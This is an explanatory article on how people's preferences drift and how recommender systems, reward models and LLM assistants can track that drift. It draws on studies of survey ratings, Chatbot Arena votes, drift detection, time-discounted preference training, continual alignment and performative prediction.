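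People's accounts of their own choices can also be unreliable. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers had used few features but still rated relatively many as influential. Some may have been describing the considerations they approve of, which is more useful for learning what they would endorse than for predicting what they will choose tomorrow. How often Ben flips also doesn't settle whether his tired answers deserve as much weight as his rested ones.

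### Life events over thirteen weeks

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. One aim was to make the simulated users in a test of language models change their preferences at a realistic rate. Participants took seven surveys about two weeks apart, each time rating the same 52 items, such as spicy food, crowds and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. In each survey they also described a new event they expected in the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences relevant to it. Two weeks later they rated those six again and reported whether the event had happened.

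Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, in either direction. Three points is a large move, equal to going from neutral to one end of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this condition. The answer to "how often do preferences change?" depends heavily on the cut-off:

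| Minimum move in a rating | Events after which two to five of the six ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that moved, in those events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 |

A one-point move may mean only that someone was torn between "like" and "strongly like" and chose differently this time. Raising the cut-off for what counts as a change removes much of that noise, but it also discards small but real changes. No cut-off can show that the event caused the change.

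It is unknown how much of the 17.5% would have occurred without the planned events. Participants whose planned event, such as a new job, fell through had chosen six preferences in the same way and rated them twice over the same two weeks, so their ratings would indicate how much movement to expect without the event. Participants reported delays and cancellations, but Li and colleagues left those events out of the estimate and give no figure for them. The released data include the status of 960 planned events, so another researcher could compare the ratings of participants whose events did and did not happen.

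Noise would have to be considerable to produce the whole figure alone. If ratings moved independently, about 13% of them would have to jump by three points or more in two weeks for no lasting reason. Events that met the condition would then have had about 2.2 moved ratings on average, but the actual average was 2.61. The higher average is consistent with one event changing several related preferences together. But a few participants who answered carelessly throughout could also produce it, so the clustering does not replace the missing comparison.

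Anticipation could also add to the movement in ratings. Someone may rate outdoor exercise very highly the week before her first hiking holiday and return to her ordinary rating afterwards. The two ratings would differ by several points, mainly because the first was unusually high.

The survey collected some of the reasons that were missing for the kidney choices. Participants forecast their own later ratings, and from the third survey onward they could explain why a rating differed from their forecast by two or more points. They could also report other important events in their lives.

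All but one of the 160 participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. How often they changed their minds is a poor guide to how often retired people do, but they may resemble the workers whose judgments are used to train reward models.

### A year of votes on unchanged chatbots

Researchers can study change in a large enough crowd without asking each person twice, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Chen and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena had begun to reject answers they would once have accepted. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. They compared each pair only with itself at other dates, so that the arrival of better models could not affect the result. On average, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a mean level of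 17.1%.

Averaging does not remove noise that affects everybody at once, such as a news story that makes a week's visitors more critical. When Chen and colleagues allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair, the standard error of the monthly rise, which measures its statistical uncertainty, was 0.07 points. It increased to 0.18 when they also allowed for shocks shared by all votes in the same week. The rise is still more than nine times its standard error, but it is less certain than the total of a million votes would suggest.

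The evidence that the ranking stayed stable comes from January to August 2024, when the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, while the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the study, which began in May 2023, but those months had few votes on a small set of models.

In the threshold model described earlier, a visitor can reject the same two models more often because her standard has risen or because she notices more faults. She can also do so because the answers really are worse, if people ask harder questions, the provider runs the model differently, or the website has changed. Chen and colleagues tested these outside explanations in turn:

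- The public log contains no prompts, but it does record their language and length, and tags for difficulty. The rise was 1.63 points a month after adjusting for language, difficulty and the presence of code or mathematics, and 1.30 points among easy, single-question English prompts.
- A provider that changed a model's instructions or limits would often change how much it wrote. Among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points.
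- Programmers changed the code of the voting page 56 times. When Chen and colleagues used only the trend between one change and the next, they found a rise of 1.03 points.

The rise remained in every test but was smaller in some. The differences are hard to interpret because the tests use different votes and models. Still, harder prompts or changes to the site may account for part of the original 1.71-point rise.

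A change in who votes could also have produced the trend. If early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones sceptics, the votes would become harsher without anybody changing their mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. In 11,642 votes where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68. The second comparison is similar to the repeated cases in the kidney study, except that the visitor could ask a different question each time.

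However, each "voter" in the log is a network address. A family or an office sharing one address can look like a single person, and someone who votes from home and then from a train can look like two. If different members of a household voted in different months, some of the change "within a voter" would be a difference between people. This would make the comparison misleading only if the later users of shared addresses were consistently harsher than the earlier ones.

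On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. They had no earlier votes on the site to learn from, so they probably arrived with higher expectations. Voters were no harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, which is evidence against explaining the harsher votes as a brief reaction to contrast.

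### Using unchanged models as a reference

The rise was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could use some models to correct the results for others. Suppose people reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 22% in April, while the share rises by 6 points in comparisons between other, unchanged models. Then only 1 of the 7 points is specific to this model, and the other 6 are not evidence that it has got worse.

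Chen and colleagues corrected the results of 18 fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they estimated monthly shifts from pairs that did not include it and subtracted those shifts from its results. Before the correction, 17 models had a significant rise, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

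The correction removes anything that affects all the models together, such as visitors raising their standards or asking harder questions, so it helps an operator tell whether one model has got worse. To measure how satisfied people are now, the operator needs the uncorrected figure, because visitors with higher standards really are less satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both figures.

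The rise in voters' standards barely showed in the raw figure for the whole site, because better answers roughly offset it. Voters marked both answers as bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month.

Chatbot Arena attracted people interested in comparing AI systems, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly. The votes also do not record which other systems people had been using. The average quality of models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so its effect cannot be distinguished from the effects of anything else that grew over the same months.

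### What makes preferences move

Psychologists have studied several processes that could change people's preferences. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses equations to model three of them in users of recommendation systems.

In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, each additional showing of a made-up product's shape raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points. Curmei and colleagues represent the effect by moving a person's preference part of the way towards each item she sees:

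new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast preferences move. In a simplified version with a single scale, suppose a customer's taste for spicy food is at 2, the dishes she is shown are at 10, and γ is 0.1. Her taste moves to 2.8 after one dish and to about 7.2 after ten.

Habits can form through operant conditioning, in which people repeat what has turned out well and avoid what has turned out badly. In Curmei and colleagues' model, people judge outcomes against their expectations. A meal that is better than a customer's recent average moves her towards that kind of food, and a worse one moves her away. When they simulated a system that always recommended the top-scoring item, the user's enthusiasm grew until her expectations caught up with it. After a slight disappointment, her interest then fell until she was bored.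 Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, so their equation may be wrong even if operant conditioning does affect preferences.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of pleasure to fade back towards an ordinary level. In one experiment, listeners rated a song 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. Curmei and colleagues model this by replacing the item in the equation above with a fixed baseline, so a person's preferences drift back to that baseline whatever she is shown. Chen and colleagues favour a related explanation for the Arena votes, in which people judge an answer against all the similar answers they have seen. As chatbots improve, that standard rises, and the same answer seems worse.

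Repeated exposure should move a preference further the longer it continues, while adaptation should undo part of an earlier change. A researcher who measures someone only just before and just after a new experience cannot tell how much of the difference will last. Li and colleagues kept asking about the preferences linked to earlier events, so they could see how many of the large changes had reversed a month or two later.

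The equations do not give the rates at which preferences change on real services. Curmei and colleagues ran simulations without fitting them to platform data, and many of the experiments they cite lasted seconds or minutes.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on preference change and adds causes that work over very different periods. Hunger makes people more impatient, but only until they eat. People often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is within reach, although they have learned nothing new. Over decades, people's priorities tend to shift from novelty and the approval of others towards emotional stability and close relationships. A dinner service that could observe hunger might treat it as an input, but would have to learn the slower changes from new evidence.

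Choosing can change a preference, because people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if they had no firm view beforehand. Kanwal and Tran also point out that people can express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Repeated questioning may therefore alter the preferences it is meant to measure. The kidney study's participants made up to 300 choices, and that practice may have led some to simplify their rules. To check, a researcher could give one group all five sessions and another only the first and last, then compare how far each group's preferences moved.

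## How can a model keep up with changing preferences?

A record from last week is better evidence of what someone wants today than a record from last year, but a service has far fewer records from last week. A model that learns only from the newest records will treat noise as preference, while a model that weights all records equally will keep serving preferences that people have dropped.

### How far back to look

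Suppose the dinner service asks a customer every day to rate how much she would like meat that evening. Her ratings vary around her real preference with a standard deviation of σ, and that preference moves by δ a day, always in the same direction. The service estimates her current preference by averaging her last n ratings.

Averaging n independent answers leaves a squared error of σ²/n from noise. The average answer is also about n/2 days old, so the estimate lags behind her preference by about δn/2. Squaring the lag and adding it to the noise gives

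squared error ≈ σ²/n + δ²n²/4.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, at

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

If σ is 1 and δ is 0.01, the best window is about 27 days. The table gives the squared error for some other windows and rates of change.

| Days averaged | Preference does not move | Moves 0.01 a day | Moves 0.02 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
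| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| 90 | 0.011 | 0.214 | 0.821 |
| 365 | 0.003 | 3.333 | 13.325 |

With a 365-day window and a preference that moves 0.01 a day, the estimate has almost no noise but is about 1.8 points out of date. Using only the customer's latest answer would be more accurate. Doubling δ shortens the best window from 27 days to 17 and raises its error from 0.055 to 0.088, so faster change reduces accuracy even when the service picks the best window. If her preference isn't moving, a 27-day window discards useful data, and its error is more than thirteen times that of the 365-day window.

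The best window depends on how a preference moves as well as how fast. If each day's step of 0.01 were equally likely to go up or down, many steps would cancel out and the best window would be about 173 days. After a single sudden change, such as giving up meat on 1 January, the window should start on that day.

In practice the service knows neither δ nor the kind of movement. Earlier theorists had found that the best window for training a classifier shrinks as drift gets faster, in the same way as in the formula above, but their methods needed an upper limit on the drift in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed that requirement. Its algorithm starts with the most recent record and repeatedly tries doubling the window, comparing the estimates from the last r records with those from the last 2r. It continues as long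 as noise could explain the difference, and otherwise stops and keeps r.

In the dinner example, drift creates a gap of about 0.16 between the averages for the last 32 and the last 64 days, while noise alone typically produces a gap of about 0.125. Between the last 64 and the last 128 days, drift contributes 0.32 and noise only 0.09. A rule that stops lengthening the window when the gap exceeds twice the typical noise would most often settle on 64 days. The squared error there is 0.118, about double the lowest achievable if δ were known. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, their algorithm always stays within a constant factor of the best window. The constant is large because the proof multiplies the noise term by 21, so the guarantee means little for a customer with a few dozen orders.

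### Forgetting gradually

A window counts a 27-day-old answer in full and ignores a 28-day-old one. A service can avoid this sudden cutoff by multiplying each answer's weight by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every day of its age. With the numbers above, the best γ is about 0.93, which halves an answer's weight about every nine days. This gives almost the same error as the best window.

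Windows and discounting both weight a record by its age alone, which worked badly on film ratings. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) used ratings from the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Users' tastes and their use of the rating scale changed over the years, but predictions improved as Koren weakened the discount on old ratings, and were best with no discount. He concluded that both methods lose too much signal. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, his own model has one component for everything that predicts a user's long-term behaviour and another for signs of passing noise, such as abrupt changes.

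The window calculation helps explain this result. Someone who rates one film a month leaves a single rating in any 27-day window, and tastes don't ordinarily change fast enough to make one rating a better guide than several years of them. Old records also stay accurate about tastes that haven't changed. For example, a customer who has given up meat may still dislike mushrooms.

### Watching for errors

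A service can update its model only when the predictions start to fail, rather than constantly. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) reviewed a decade of drift detectors that track a deployed model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain. They call updating after an alarm "active" adaptation and constant updating "passive".

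One detector, STEPD, compares a model's accuracy on recent cases with its accuracy on earlier ones. For the service that always suggests meat, accuracy fell from 66% to 42% after customers' weekday wish for meat halved. If the detector has 1,000 earlier orders, 660 of them predicted correctly, and 13 of the first 30 orders after the change match the prediction, the drop is about 2.4 standard errors. At STEPD's usual settings, that triggers a warning but does not yet count as drift. Once there have been 50 orders since the change, 21 of them predicted correctly, the drop is 3.3 standard errors and the detector signals drift. In many systems, the warning starts the training of a new model on the incoming data, and the drift signal puts that model into use.

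ADWIN, another common detector, also sets the length of the window. It tries every way of cutting the stored results into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by too much. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

A service can detect a change in preferences much faster when all its customers share it than when it occurs in only one. If a test needs fifty orders, a large delivery app can collect them within minutes, but a single customer who orders twice a week takes about six months to place that many, and by then she has probably complained or left.

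Detectors of this kind also need to find out quickly whether each prediction was right, which Bayram and colleagues identify as the main challenge for such detectors. A prediction about an order can be checked the same evening, but one about a loan can take years to check. The predictions of a reward model used to train a chatbot may never be checked, because the comparisons stop when the developers stop paying people to make them. Some detectors instead estimate errors from the model's predictions or confidence, but these estimates miss changes in what people want when their requests stay the same.

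Once a service detects a change, it still has to decide what to do with the old model. Bayram and colleagues use the term "stability–plasticity dilemma" for the conflict between keeping knowledge that may become useful again and replacing knowledge that has gone out of date. One response is to keep several models and weight each by its recent accuracy. A method called Dynamic Weighted Majority multiplies a model's weight by a fixed factor when it predicts wrongly. If the factor is one half, three wrong meat suggestions in January cut the weight of last autumn's model to an eighth of what it was. This approach works well for a customer who gives up meat every January and resumes in February, provided the service has kept last January's model.

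### Discounting old comparisons

The comparisons used to train language models can be weighted too. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) starts from direct preference optimisation, a training method that skips the separate reward model. The method scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is to give it than a frozen earlier copy is. Training then raises the scores of answers people chose relative to those they rejected, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model.

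Son and colleagues let the scores in that formula depend on time. If r(A,t) is the score of answer A at time t, then

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A,t) − r(B,t))).

The goal is to learn the scores at the present time, T. Each old comparison therefore enters the training loss as if it were evidence about today's scores, but with a weight that falls with its age:

loss = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(chosen over rejected at time T).

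A comparison from the latest step before T has a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, the value in several of the experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in 13 or 14 steps. In a 100-step data set, the latest 20 steps then have about 65% of the total weight. Setting γ to 1 gives every comparison the same weight, as in the ordinary method.

The theory behind the method allows preferences to change in any way, gradually or suddenly, as long as the total change over the period stays below a known limit. Under that and some other conditions, for a simplified class of models, the guaranteed error shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons, rather than the square root as in standard methods with fixed preferences. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

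No existing data set records the same people's comparisons over years of changing preferences, so Son and colleagues built the drift themselves and trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the results:

- For gradual change, they took survey answers on global issues and blended them step by step from the answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, against around 55% for the ordinary one.
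- For sudden change, they labelled one part of a data set with one reward model and the rest with another. When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most examples, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.
- In a third data set, the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and discounting gained more than 10 points.

When there was no drift, the two methods performed equally well. This helps a developer who is unsure whether preferences have changed, though the result comes from one data set, which was large enough that reducing the effective amount of data did not hurt performance. The researchers also tried writing the time step into each prompt and training as usual, but this made no meaningful difference, which is consistent with the earlier point about using the date as an input.

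The results are probably better than a developer should expect from real data. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, the formula for γ used the date of the switch, which nobody would normally know. A rough guess may be good enough, though, since final accuracy in the simpler synthetic tests was much the same for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9. Germans are also an imperfect substitute for Americans who have changed their minds, since a real change might affect only a few related questions. The method can't take advantage of that because it applies one γ to every comparison, so a three-year-old judgment that one proof is correct and another is wrong fades as fast as a three-year-old judgment about tone.

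Discounting also updates a model only once. Son and colleagues point out that the model does not change after training, so it will reflect earlier preferences when people use it later.

### Inferring preferences from a few recent choices

A model can adapt without retraining if its input includes a person's recent choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models on many people's choices so that, given a short list of examples from someone new, they would work out what that person values and predict her next choice. A service could treat a customer who has given up meat as someone new, and would only have to put her latest orders on the list.

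Sun and colleagues found that the simplified network they analysed could not accurately recover a person's preferences from choices alone. The network averages the person's choices and multiplies the result by numbers fixed during training. Suppose one customer values curry 2 points above stew and another values it 4 points above. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first chooses curry 88% of the time and the second 98%. Counting each curry as +1 and each stew as −1 gives averages of 0.76 and 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.76 into 2 turns 0.96 into about 2.5 instead of 4. The network therefore understates stronger preferences more, which can distort how it weighs features against each other when several matter.

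Response times can supply the missing information, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model that the researchers use, evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. It follows that

average choice / average response time = 2 × difference in reward.

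The right-hand side doubles when the preference doubles, so a fixed multiplier now works for both customers.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated people whose preferences either resembled those in the training data or did not. When the model was given only choices, its accuracy was 92.5% for familiar preferences and 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. When it was also given response times, its accuracy was 90.5% and 87.5%. The researchers then used an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples from each unfamiliar group, the model predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%.

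The paper's proof that a model cannot adapt from choices alone covers only a one-layer network with a fixed linear step at the end, although the paper presents the limit as fundamental. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies determine differences in reward, so a network that could compute the curve relating the two would not need response times, given enough choices. The experiments do support the claim that response times help when few choices have been observed. The researchers acknowledge that response times are hard to collect outside a laboratory. They can also be hard to interpret, since a customer who takes four minutes to choose a dish may be undecided or distracted.

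The service must also decide how many recent choices to put on the list, and the same window calculation applies. A customer may take two months to place sixteen orders, and if she gave up meat three weeks ago, most of those orders reflect her old preferences.

### Updating without forgetting

When developers train a language model further on new data, it often gets worse at things it did well before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to keep training language models, measures this with a forgetting rate. The rate is the average drop, across earlier tasks, from the model's best past score to its score after all the training. If a model's accuracy has fallen from a peak of 80% to 60% on one task and from 70% to 65% on another, its forgetting rate is 12.5 points.

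The survey compares seven methods on T5-Large, an older language model. Training on one task after another, with no protection against forgetting, produced an average forgetting rate of 40 points. O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of added weights and discourages overlap between them, reduced this to 9. Without protection, the average score on one benchmark also depended heavily on the order of the tasks, at 34 in one order and 56 in another. These tests used ordinary language tasks rather than changing preferences, but they show how much an unprotected update can damage what a model has already learned.

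Continual alignment is the same exercise with human preferences as the training target. The methods in the survey add a second term to the loss:

loss = error on current preferences + λ × distance from the earlier model's behaviour.

Some methods also store past preferences for the model to draw on. A larger λ preserves more of what the model learned in earlier training but lets it change less freely.

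The same term also protects preferences that people have abandoned. Suppose the dinner service retrains its model after the customer gives up meat. The model should stop offering her lamb curry but keep warning her about peanuts, to which she is allergic. Both behaviours come from earlier training, and a single λ makes both harder to change. Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which a behaviour that people still want gets worse, from conflict, in which a new preference is incompatible with an old one. They find that most current methods deal only with forgetting. They describe the unsolved part as deciding which values to preserve, update or apply only in some contexts. One proposal is to keep safety rules in a part of the model that later training doesn't change and to put other preferences in small modules that developers can replace. That would protect the peanut warning,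 but only if somebody had first classified it as a safety rule.

### Six months of conversation with one person

Personal assistants built on language models can follow changes more directly, because they can read what a user has told them over months. Li and colleagues tested how well 25 language models do this, using 360 simulated users whose preferences change at a rate taken from their survey of 160 people. Each simulated user has a history of about 4,300 conversational turns over six months. Occasionally a life event changes some of the user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a woman who liked to explore questions through Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model must pick the reply that suits her from five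 options.

The relevant preference has changed in 59% of these questions, and in those cases one of the wrong options fits the earlier preference. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the 25 models, answered 52.8% of all 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had got wrong without seeing the history.

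If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options, the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. Its share was above 25% for every model, but the average was only 29.2%. All 25 models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. They did poorly on unchanged preferences too, so a failure to update explains only a small part of the low scores.

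Other versions of the test give stronger evidence that the models have trouble updating. When the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, and the history was shorter, the models did slightly better on unchanged preferences and slightly worse on changed ones. In these versions, 47.7% of the errors were choices of the outdated option. If the problem were finding old remarks in a long history, the models would have done better on changed preferences.

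Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. With the full history, the models answered 28.5% and 63.5% correctly. They did no better with only the relevant conversations, scoring 27.0% and 58.0%. The researchers then added one sentence in which the user stated the change, and accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Both models could evidently use a new preference when the user stated it, but they often failed to infer it from a promotion or a diagnosis.

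Some of those inferences may be doubtful. A new chief executive, for example, could just as well want more Socratic discussion as a break from using direct frameworks all day. For 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference in 87% of cases. Most of the answers are therefore reasonable inferences, but a perfect score would be suspicious because the majority did not choose the intended answer in the other 13%.

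Tools that search the history or keep notes on the user did not substantially improve scores on questions about changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on these questions with the full history and 42.2% when it read only ten turns selected by a keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would (22.1%). A question about being respected or liked shares few words with a conversation about a new job. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a tool that stores facts about the user, and 19.3% with the full history. When the two newer models answered from their own notes, which they had been instructed to update with any changed preferences, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, worse than when they read the same conversations directly.

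Updating is easier when the new information is explicit. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can revise stored facts about a user, drawn from real chatbot conversations, after reading a new conversation. The score, F1, combines the share of the correct facts that the model includes with the share of its facts that are correct. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.78, and three other models scored above 0.75. Two human annotators matched each other at 0.84, so the best models were not far behind people. However, GPT-5.2 also wrote the new conversations, which may have made them easier for it to interpret. Memory tools again had mixed effects. The most helpful one raised GPT-4.1 mini's score for following users' preferences from 0.50 to 0.79, but all seven made the model worse at distinguishing facts about the user from things the user had said in role-play.

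An assistant can ask about preferences as well as infer them. Since one plain sentence helped more than any search or memory tool, it could ask the new chief executive whether she still wants Socratic discussion. Too many such questions would be tiresome, and her answer would go out of date like any other record, but a question after a major life event is a small burden compared with months of replies in the wrong style.

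### Why the preference changed

All of these methods adjust the model when the records change. Mazzetto and Upfal assume nothing about how the data drift, and Son and colleagues assume only that the total drift is limited. Assuming so little makes the methods widely applicable, but it also means they don't account for why the records changed.

Suppose three customers switch from lamb curry to lentil stew for a month. One has thought about it and decided to stop eating meat. Another has a new phone with a smaller screen and now has to scroll to see the curry. The third has seen an advertisement for the stew at the top of the app every evening. As in the kidney study, they made the same choices for different reasons, but a model that uses a window, a discount factor or a list of recent choices would make the same update for all three. Response times might show how strongly each customer prefers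 the stew, but they wouldn't show the reason.

A method with a shorter averaging window follows all three customers' recent choices more closely. After 27 days of stew, a 27-day average consists entirely of stew, while those days make up only 7% of a 365-day average. A service using the longer window would be less affected by the advertisement and the small screen, but it would keep offering curry for months to the customer who has decided to give up meat. Changing the window's length therefore serves some of these customers better and others worse.

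To treat them differently, the service needs information about causes, such as what customers saw before ordering or how they answer when asked. It already has some of this information because it chose what to put at the top of the app. If it ignores that information and retrains on the month's orders, its next model will learn from choices that its own suggestions helped produce.

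## What happens when a model's predictions change the people it predicts?

A dinner service estimates how spicy its customers like their food and puts dishes of about that spiciness at the top of its app. After some weeks of seeing these dishes, customers like spicier food than before. The service retrains on their new orders, raises its estimate and suggests spicier dishes. This can happen even when nobody plans to change anyone's taste and the training objective doesn't reward influence, because the service only has to fit the latest orders and choose dishes to match.

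Economists argued about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a graph of the outcome each forecast would cause fits inside a square. If the outcome also changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that people given that forecast behave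 as they would have without one.

### Fitting a model to its own effects

The machine-learning version comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), whose paper is also called *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it concerns. Let θ stand for a model's settings, which in the dinner example are just one number, the estimated taste for spice. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that people produce once the model with settings θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning that distribution is the same for every θ. Here it varies, and the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

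PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and how people respond to them. A developer who doesn't know D cannot minimise this directly. The usual practice is to collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and repeat:

next θ = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(current θ).

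Suppose the customers' average taste would be 2 without the service, and the suggestions add half of the model's estimate, θ, so that average taste after deployment is 2 + 0.5θ. The service starts with θ = 0, so the orders reflect an average taste of 2, and retraining on them gives θ = 2. That model raises taste to 3, the next model has θ = 3, and taste rises to 3.5. Further rounds give 3.75, 3.875 and so on, approaching 4.

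The process stops at 4, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it generates, so retraining returns the same one. The service would now report excellent accuracy, but people's taste would have been 2 without its suggestions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected at a stable point never provide evidence against the model.

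### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges if people don't respond too strongly, which they measure by a sensitivity ε. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing θ by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. In the dinner example, everyone's taste shifts by half a unit for each unit of θ, so ε is 0.5.

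The condition also depends on the shape of the loss. Let γ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes, and let β limit how fast its slope changes when θ or the data change. If

ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be below 1. The distances in the example are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, halving each time as the formula implies.

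If average taste is 2 + 1.2θ instead, the successive models are 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, and they keep growing. The equation still has a solution, at −10, but retraining moves away from it. People's taste for chillies has a limit, so at some point their response would weaken, the straight line would no longer describe it well, and the estimate would probably settle at a high level.

People can also react against a prediction. If taste were 2 − 0.5θ, perhaps because customers avoid whatever the app promotes, successive models would be 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.25, approaching 1.33 from both sides. If people react abruptly, the models may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining keeps alternating between 1 and 0. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives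 an example that suggests car navigation can behave like this. The system predicts that a small road will be fastest after a concert, many drivers take it, and the road becomes congested.

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that adding a penalty on large predictions to the loss can make retraining converge even when people respond strongly to the predictions. With squared error and a penalty of weight δ, each new estimate is the observed taste divided by 1 + δ. If taste is 2 + 1.2θ, where θ is the current estimate, and δ is 1, the next estimate is 1 + 0.6θ. Successive estimates are 1, 1.6 and 1.96, and they converge to 2.5. People's taste is then 2 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 5, twice the model's estimate.

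Hardt assumes that some part of people's response does not come from the model, and calls it the stable signal. If the model's influence is equally strong for every dish, the final estimates are all the same multiple of the stable signal. Despite the shrinking, they therefore rank the dishes as people would have ranked them without the model.

If predictions influence some ratings more than others, they can change which option people prefer. For example, customers might rate lentil stew at 3 and lamb curry at 2 without the service. If predictions don't affect the stew's rating, it stays at 3. If the curry's rating is 2 + 0.5θ, where θ is its predicted rating, repeated retraining without a penalty brings it to 4. People who would have preferred stew now prefer curry, and the model correctly predicts that preference.

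### The stable model is not always the most accurate

In the one-number example, the stable model is also performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest performative risk of all models. The average squared error under θ is the variance of people's tastes plus (2 − 0.5θ)², which is smallest at the stable model, θ = 4. The stable model is optimal here because the suggestions shift everyone's taste by the same amount, so the variance stays the same.

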